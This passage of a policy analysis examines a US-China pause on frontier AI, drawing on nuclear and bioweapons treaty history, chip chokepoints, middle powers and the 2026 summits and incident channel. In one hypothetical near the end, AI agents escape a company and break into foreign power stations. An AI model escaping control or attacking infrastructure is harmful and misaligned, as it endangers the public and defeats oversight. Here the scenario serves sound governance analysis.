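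Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI, while hiding, dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This approach would be safer than a permanent threat of sabotage if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects. But inspectors cannot count chips that a government has hidden and dispersed, so a pause would be much harder to verify.

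### What happened when states broke earlier agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought openly from France. International inspectors had access to it and had found no breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed an undeclared reactor that Syria had been building for about six years. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it.

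Iran, also a member of the treaty, concealed work on uranium enrichment for about 18 years before inspectors confirmed it in 2003. Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A 2015 agreement achieved more by removing about 98% of Iran's enriched uranium. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to rebuild its stock. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, after which inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and eight months later the United States and Iran were at war.

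A strike on a data centre could do more lasting harm than one on Iran's nuclear programme, because very few countries can make advanced chips, whereas Iran can make its own centrifuges. But model weights and training methods would survive if copies existed elsewhere. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China both have them.

North Korea shows how a country can break an agreement and then leave it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspectors first visited in 1992 and found within months that it had misreported its plutonium. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused it of running a secret uranium programme, which had probably been under way for several years. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested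 a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first major sanctions only after that test. The country became much poorer but went on to build dozens of warheads.

The artillery within range of Seoul discouraged an attack, and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. A powerful neighbour could protect a hold-out in AI equally well. However, North Korea mined its own uranium, while most countries would have to import advanced chips. The time to respond may also be much shorter. Other governments had almost four years between North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first test, and a few crude bombs did not overturn the balance of power. In Gan's example, the response window starts at a year.

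The Soviet Union went unpunished for the largest known breach of an arms treaty. It signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

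American and British leaders raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Mikhail Gorbachev only in private, because they did not want to endanger his reforms and arms agreements. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories. American officials still say that Russia has an offensive programme. A president who needed China's cooperation on trade or Taiwan might be just as reluctant to confront it over an AI violation.

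The Soviet case also weakens the hope that a whistleblower will soon expose a large secret project. Frontier training is easier to detect from outside than biological weapons research. But the long delay in discovering the Soviet program was survivable because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and a similar delay in discovering a superintelligence project might not be.

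### Containing a state that refuses to join

A hold-out could undermine a pause without breaking any promise. In a post on hold-outs, MIRI writes that such a country might attract researchers whose work had become illegal elsewhere, host secret projects for treaty members, or sell AI services more cheaply because its companies had fewer rules to follow. Every country outside the agreement would also add to the cost of monitoring.

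MIRI argues that a coalition could contain hold-outs by controlling chips, chip factories and cloud services. American companies design most AI chips, and almost all production depends on the chipmaker TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. If the coalition stopped selling to a hold-out, that country's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban their citizens from helping forbidden research anywhere in the world, and could arrest those who did. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's data centres for approved work. A hold-out that still moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

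This plan could work well against Russia if China joined the coalition. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Sberbank says Russian developers are up to nine months behind the leaders, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years. The longer estimate is more believable, since Sberbank sells AI and its chief executive complains that the company cannot get modern chips. Sberbank has been negotiating to buy chips from Chinese makers, so China could do much to contain or help Russian AI.

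If China stayed out, the coalition would have little chance of stopping Chinese development. If China already has the equivalent of two million H100s, 1% of them could repeat GPT-5's training run in about three months. An embargo would make it harder for China to add more chips. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* describes China getting more out of older lithography machines while its own tools remain years behind. But Zhipu has already developed a model on Chinese chips, and an embargo would give Beijing another reason to expand production. Over time, China could also supply other hold-outs.

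More efficient training methods would weaken containment even if China joined the coalition. If methods kept improving at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years a hold-out with 1,000 H100s could train a model that matches GPT-5 in about ten weeks, instead of the five years it would need today. The hold-out would still be far from superintelligence, but controls on chips mainly delay progress. To contain hold-outs for decades, the coalition would also have to enforce the restrictions on research, including in countries that never accepted them.

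### What the middle powers control

Several countries that build few frontier models make equipment that every developer needs, or could help to check an agreement.

| Country or group | What it has | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Stop selling or servicing machines |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI processors | Record buyers and stop deliveries |
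| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three makers of advanced AI memory | Withhold memory |
| Japan | Specialised chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Withhold supplies and repairs |
| European Union | Suppliers of optics and lasers to ASML, and a large market | Ban AI services from hold-outs |
| Britain | A government institute that tests frontier models | Test models and host talks |
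| Gulf states | Money, energy and sites for data centres | Admit inspectors and turn away cheats |
| India | Engineers, a large market and ties to rival powers | Refuse to host banned research and help certify compliance |

Even China depends on some of these countries. According to Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon China used. But Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested how much influence such control gives a middle power.

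The Dutch experience with export controls is not encouraging. From 2022 to 2024 the United States negotiated with the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's older machines to China, and Dutch business lost billions of dollars in sales. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington legal ways to block their export. The Netherlands can therefore refuse to supply a country much more easily than it can supply one against American wishes. Refusing to supply a country also encourages it to find alternatives. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says China's experience shows that sustained investment can get round a chokepoint.

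Many of these countries already belong to Pax Silica, which the US State Department created in December 2025 to make supply chains less dependent on China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that it has 24 signatories, including the European Union, which joined in June 2026 after France had objected. The Netherlands joined too, though Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* describes Dutch concern about an American bill that could stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The group could help enforce an embargo, but Beijing would hardly trust it to judge China's compliance, since it was built to reduce China's influence.

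Other middle powers might be more acceptable as referees. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could certify AI systems when the great powers cannot check each other's claims. South Korea's membership of Pax Silica would count against it in Beijing, and any referee would need inspectors skilled enough to examine frontier models. The Gulf states could offer access to the large data centres they host, but Iran's attacks have made building there riskier. Stargate UAE, a campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, is reportedly under review.

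*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the leaders of Canada, France, Norway and Finland were pushing for global controls. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. These governments could draft rules and train inspectors before the superpowers are ready to sign anything. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes a similar opportunity for Britain in its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, but says Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

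## What Washington and Beijing want and what they have agreed

A lasting pause depends on what the governments of the United States and China want, because no coalition could contain either country for long if it held out. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a way to warn each other about AI accidents. The published accounts of these meetings do not mention anyone proposing a slowdown.

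### Washington wants to talk and stay ahead

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, said that the country could not pause because China would not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a similar view. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone for years. It is a weak argument against a joint halt, because it assumes that China would refuse, and Washington has not publicly tested that by making an offer.

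Bessent's other remarks suggest that good inspections might not change his mind. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that around the Beijing summit in May, he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and said it could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". In November he told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. A joint halt would preserve the American lead, but someone who thinks safety comes from being ahead may prefer to keep the chance to extend it.

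Trump's remarks have changed more in tone than in substance. After the Beijing summit he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". At the Washington summit ten days later he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, in a speech in Shenzhen, he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI but admitted that the technology had "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

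Trump has consistently objected to rules that might make the United States lose its lead. A joint pause with reliable checks could meet that objection. But it would need foreign inspectors in American data centres and probably an international body to send them, which is close to what most people would call globalist regulation.

David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, opposes even milder measures. He called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That is a reasonable worry about any rule the leading companies help to write, but Amodei's waiting periods would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic much more than a start-up.

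Other Americans want the talks to go further, including the signers of July's open letter, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos make crisis channels and joint defence necessary, as well as export controls. He suggests that Washington consider a "protective umbrella" under which China could use advanced models to secure its infrastructure. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis.

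Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told a Chinese state media commentator that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first in building trust. California can regulate the AI companies based there, but it could not negotiate a pause with China because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

### What Chinese leaders say about the risk

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In April 2025 he had already told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of danger and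 respond to emergencies.

Officials have to take such statements seriously, but the statements do not imply a limit on how capable AI may become. When Chinese officials call AI "controllable", they can mean that people can stop a system, that it will not produce politically forbidden material, or that foreigners cannot cut off the chips it depends on. A government could make progress on all three while its companies built stronger models as fast as they could.

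In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published a more alarming warning that AI could threaten human survival. Observers disagree about how much this matters. The Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, and the editors would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership thought it absurd. But the journal publishes many writers, and an article does not commit the government to anything unless it carries the leadership's own words. The warning is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss extinction openly, but much weaker evidence that Xi believes in the danger. A similar sentence in the official summary of a Politburo meeting would be far stronger evidence of what the leadership believes.

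Some Chinese scientists have gone further than the government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line addresses the automated research that now worries American companies. The proposal shows that strict limits have support outside the West, although the signatories had no authority to speak for China.

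Mythos seems to have influenced the Chinese government more than any scientific statement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials first dismissed the model as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access to advanced AI. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse, escalating cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

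The same fear could make a pause less attractive to Beijing. If China's main worry is that it lacks a weapon its rival has, stopping AI development while it is behind would leave it without that weapon. Beijing might accept a halt if it came with access to defensive tools, which is roughly what Triolo's umbrella would offer. Washington would be reluctant to provide them, since China could also use them to attack.

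### Why Beijing suspects a slowdown

Chinese experts have described American proposals for a slowdown as a way to contain China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen, a partner at the American consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

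Chinese commentators were suspicious of the offer to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators argued in July that the Trump administration wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai. The same commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks.

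This suspicion is partly justified. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger", and Anthropic then called for tighter chip controls. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the best-known American plan for slowing down includes slowing China down more. American officials also tightened the rules on foreign data centres three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But the suspicion does not apply to every proposal. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would halt American companies while they were ahead.

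China officially wants AI rules to come from a broader group of countries. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report of a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, quotes the spokesman Guo Jiakun as wanting the United Nations to have the central role. He added that China was ready to keep talking to the United States. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an agreement on AI supply chains that Washington had signed with nine countries, Guo's colleague Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups around it (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

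A larger forum would help Beijing politically, because many developing countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. It would probably also slow negotiations. China has nonetheless been willing to deal directly with Washington, and only a bilateral agreement could stop AI development in both leading countries.

The Fudan researchers, all from the university's centre for AI governance, are more specific about what China might want in return. They call chips the most consequential and easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about AI dialogue. They also explain a Chinese security objection to the H200 chips. American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials fear that someone could tamper with them or install a back door there. China might therefore find it hard to accept American monitoring devices on its chips,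 which several plans for verifying a pause would require.

### What the Chinese laboratories want

The leading Chinese developers have not asked for a slowdown. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said for years that his company aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. These ambitions are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody in China is racing, though they belong to companies rather than the state.

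The companies also have allies in government. Lee distinguishes "security hawks" from "development boosters" in Beijing, and sees decisions on Nvidia's chips as a sign of which group is winning. The hawks accept American chips only as a short-term measure until China can supply its own, while the boosters want companies to have the computing power they need now. In Lee's account, neither group wants AI to advance more slowly. Lee also writes that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to write rules for them while speeding up their use.

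A Chinese company would still have much less freedom than an American one to resist an order to stop. The Chinese government brought its largest internet companies under control within about two years from late 2020, at great cost to their shareholders. It could halt frontier training at DeepSeek or Moonshot if Xi ordered it, but he has given no sign of wanting to do so.

### Who could speak for each government

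To negotiate limits on frontier AI, each government needs people who understand what the models can do and people with the authority to make promises, but neither the United States nor China has put both in one organisation.

In the United States, Bessent has the authority, but his department, the Treasury, does not test frontier models. The Commerce Department does, through CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has disagreed with Bessent over restrictions on AI chips. The NSA runs its own tests in secret. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new AI task force. The Fudan researchers think Bessent became the main American voice on AI in the talks partly because Sacks had left his White House post.

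Responsibility for AI is at least as scattered in China. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy, negotiates with Bessent, and the Commerce Ministry announces the results. The Cyberspace Administration reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, while the industry ministry promotes the companies that build them. Several universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it has no power over developers.

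On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the "competent department", which she did not name. She may simply have been avoiding the question, but the ministry had led the Chinese delegation at the first AI talks with the United States two years earlier, and it now referred even a question about the date elsewhere.

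Putting finance and trade officials in charge helps because Bessent and He know each other well and have direct access to their leaders. But it also ties AI to disputes over tariffs and soybeans. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too. These officials would also need technical advice before they could discuss, for example, which test results should count as dangerous, and each government would first have to settle that question internally.

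This obstacle is easier to remove than the conflict over who should lead, because governments can create a new office in a few months when their leaders want one. Until they do, a promise made by one department may not bind the others.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments did not schedule a second round of talks.

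Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the idea, although some reports made the result sound firmer than it was. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He described a planned protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

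The White House's formal summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), however, does not mention AI. It lists Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths, and new boards for trade and investment. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. No protocol on criminals and terrorists followed that month. Both leaders were probably willing to talk, but their officials had not yet worked out how, when or about what.

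Bessent's choice of subject was shrewd, because both governments fear criminals with powerful hacking tools and neither has to give anything up to oppose them. The choice also steered the talks away from what the two states themselves were building, which a pause would have to address.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

Bessent and He Lifeng held the first AI session under Trump in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Less than two weeks earlier, the NSA and two other American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Bessent then told reporters about the dialogue and said that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later a Commerce Ministry spokesman,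 He Yadong, confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks (Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The spokesman was evidently not counting the Geneva meeting of 2024.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published results after he left. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, which says the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account. It is safe to say that the two governments agreed, since they distrust each other and separately published matching statements.

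The White House overstated what the two governments had agreed. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied, in Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. It did not say that China would use the term, and Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is minor, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of a meeting. It could also cause confusion if anyone tried to negotiate limits on superintelligence in the usual sense of the word.

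China added in its statement that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the new channel, since a misunderstood AI system could do the most damage in a military crisis.

Neither side explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one government would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

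In early October, the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* was more specific about what remained to be done. It was published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that often hints at official thinking on relations with the United States. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary called for them to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to set rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for failing to do so. It also called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard.

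These demands are sensible, and the one about consequences goes further than anything American officials have described in public. But they come from only a commentary, and the Chinese government has not published such a proposal.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting, the Shenzhen summit, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology.

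Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise. It also reports new friction over chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Chen told Ng that farm trade was a much easier subject than AI or chip controls, and that an early success on farm trade could help build trust.

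The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would be the most substantial result of the year. The Chinese account of the meeting contains only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control. That doesn't contradict Bessent, because summaries of summits often leave things out, but it means that only the American side has reported the agreement.

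Bessent described the agreement in several ways during the interview, so even his own account leaves its content uncertain. He said at one point that people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, at another that AI may not act alone in "major military actions", and at another that nobody may launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the third would allow a general to approve an operation in the morning and leave thousands of drones to choose targets for the rest of the day.

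If the agreement is real, it extends the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other serious uses of force. It would be hard to check, because an observer watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a computer decided to fire. It also places no limit on how capable AI may become, a point Bessent made when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

The table shows how far the two governments' public accounts match.

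| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Agreed in September, next exchange by November | Agreed in September, next round in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed in September | China respects the American wording |
| Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists | Bessent described a planned protocol in May | The Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue in May, with no mention of a protocol |
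| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expected it in November | Absent from the summary of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human involvement in major military action | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no clear public evidence that the next round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Neither government seems to have published a date, participant list or summary for a separate session.

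Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have decided that the Shenzhen summit was enough. Yonhap had guessed in September that the "next exchange" in the White House statement referred to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent's speech could be read the same way. If so, the United States followed the literal wording of its statement, but an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran was no substitute for the technical discussion the Chinese negotiator had described. There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is operating.

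The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin article that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks closer to the companies' work, but it would still not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists support for "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone" among the summit's themes, which suggests more interest in promoting AI than in restraining it. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported from unnamed sources that the Americans had cut back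 the wider agenda by the summer, leaving the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

Trade will probably take up most of that meeting. The two leaders have to settle planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens to the truce that ends in January. They could also announce who will run the incident channel, which would require no concession from either of them, but a commitment to slow AI development is very unlikely.

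### How far an incident channel is from a pause

The channel only lets one country tell the other that something has gone wrong. It doesn't oblige either to stop anything, as a pause would, and it doesn't require them to count their chips, admit inspectors or accept a limit on training. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition itself.

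The channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose that AI agents escaped from an American company and began breaking into Chinese power stations. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message explaining what had happened, with technical details to help Chinese engineers block the agents, could keep the crisis from growing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out that such a system requires only that the two countries recognise that both are vulnerable, not that they trust each other first.

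However, the message would arrive in time only if the company noticed the escape and told its government, and officials then understood it and decided to warn a rival. Harjani notes that the plans do not involve the private companies, although they would usually be the first to know. Officials might also hesitate, because a warning would reveal what an unreleased model could do and how its developer had lost control of it. The government receiving the warning might suspect that the reported accident was a cover story for an attack.

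Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record, and in two crises the willingness to answer mattered more than the equipment. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, and China declined.

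A duty to report would be stronger than a telephone line. In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and to give details including the time, place and likely cause. The United States and China both belong to it. An AI version would also have to define which incidents governments must report. The break-in at Hugging Face in July might not have counted if the duty covered only damage in the other country, but it clearly would have if the duty covered any serious loss of control over a frontier model.

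That second kind of trigger could also link the channel to a pause. Once the two governments had agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, both could promise to suspend the type of training or research that caused the next one until they understood what had happened. This would be easier to accept than an immediate halt, because neither side would give up anything unless a loss of control occurred. But it would also tempt both to hide accidents, so it would need some of the same inspections as an ordinary pause.

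The Cold War suggests that such steps can take a long time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they communicated, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Technical talks sometimes moved faster. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs spent about seven weeks in Geneva working out whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land, and some ships, could detect most of them. That autumn the nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years. The scientists were too optimistic about detecting underground explosions, but they gave the politicians a definite proposal to negotiate over. American and Chinese engineers could hold a similar meeting on how to count AI chips or recognise a forbidden training run, but nothing the two governments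 have published so far provides for one.
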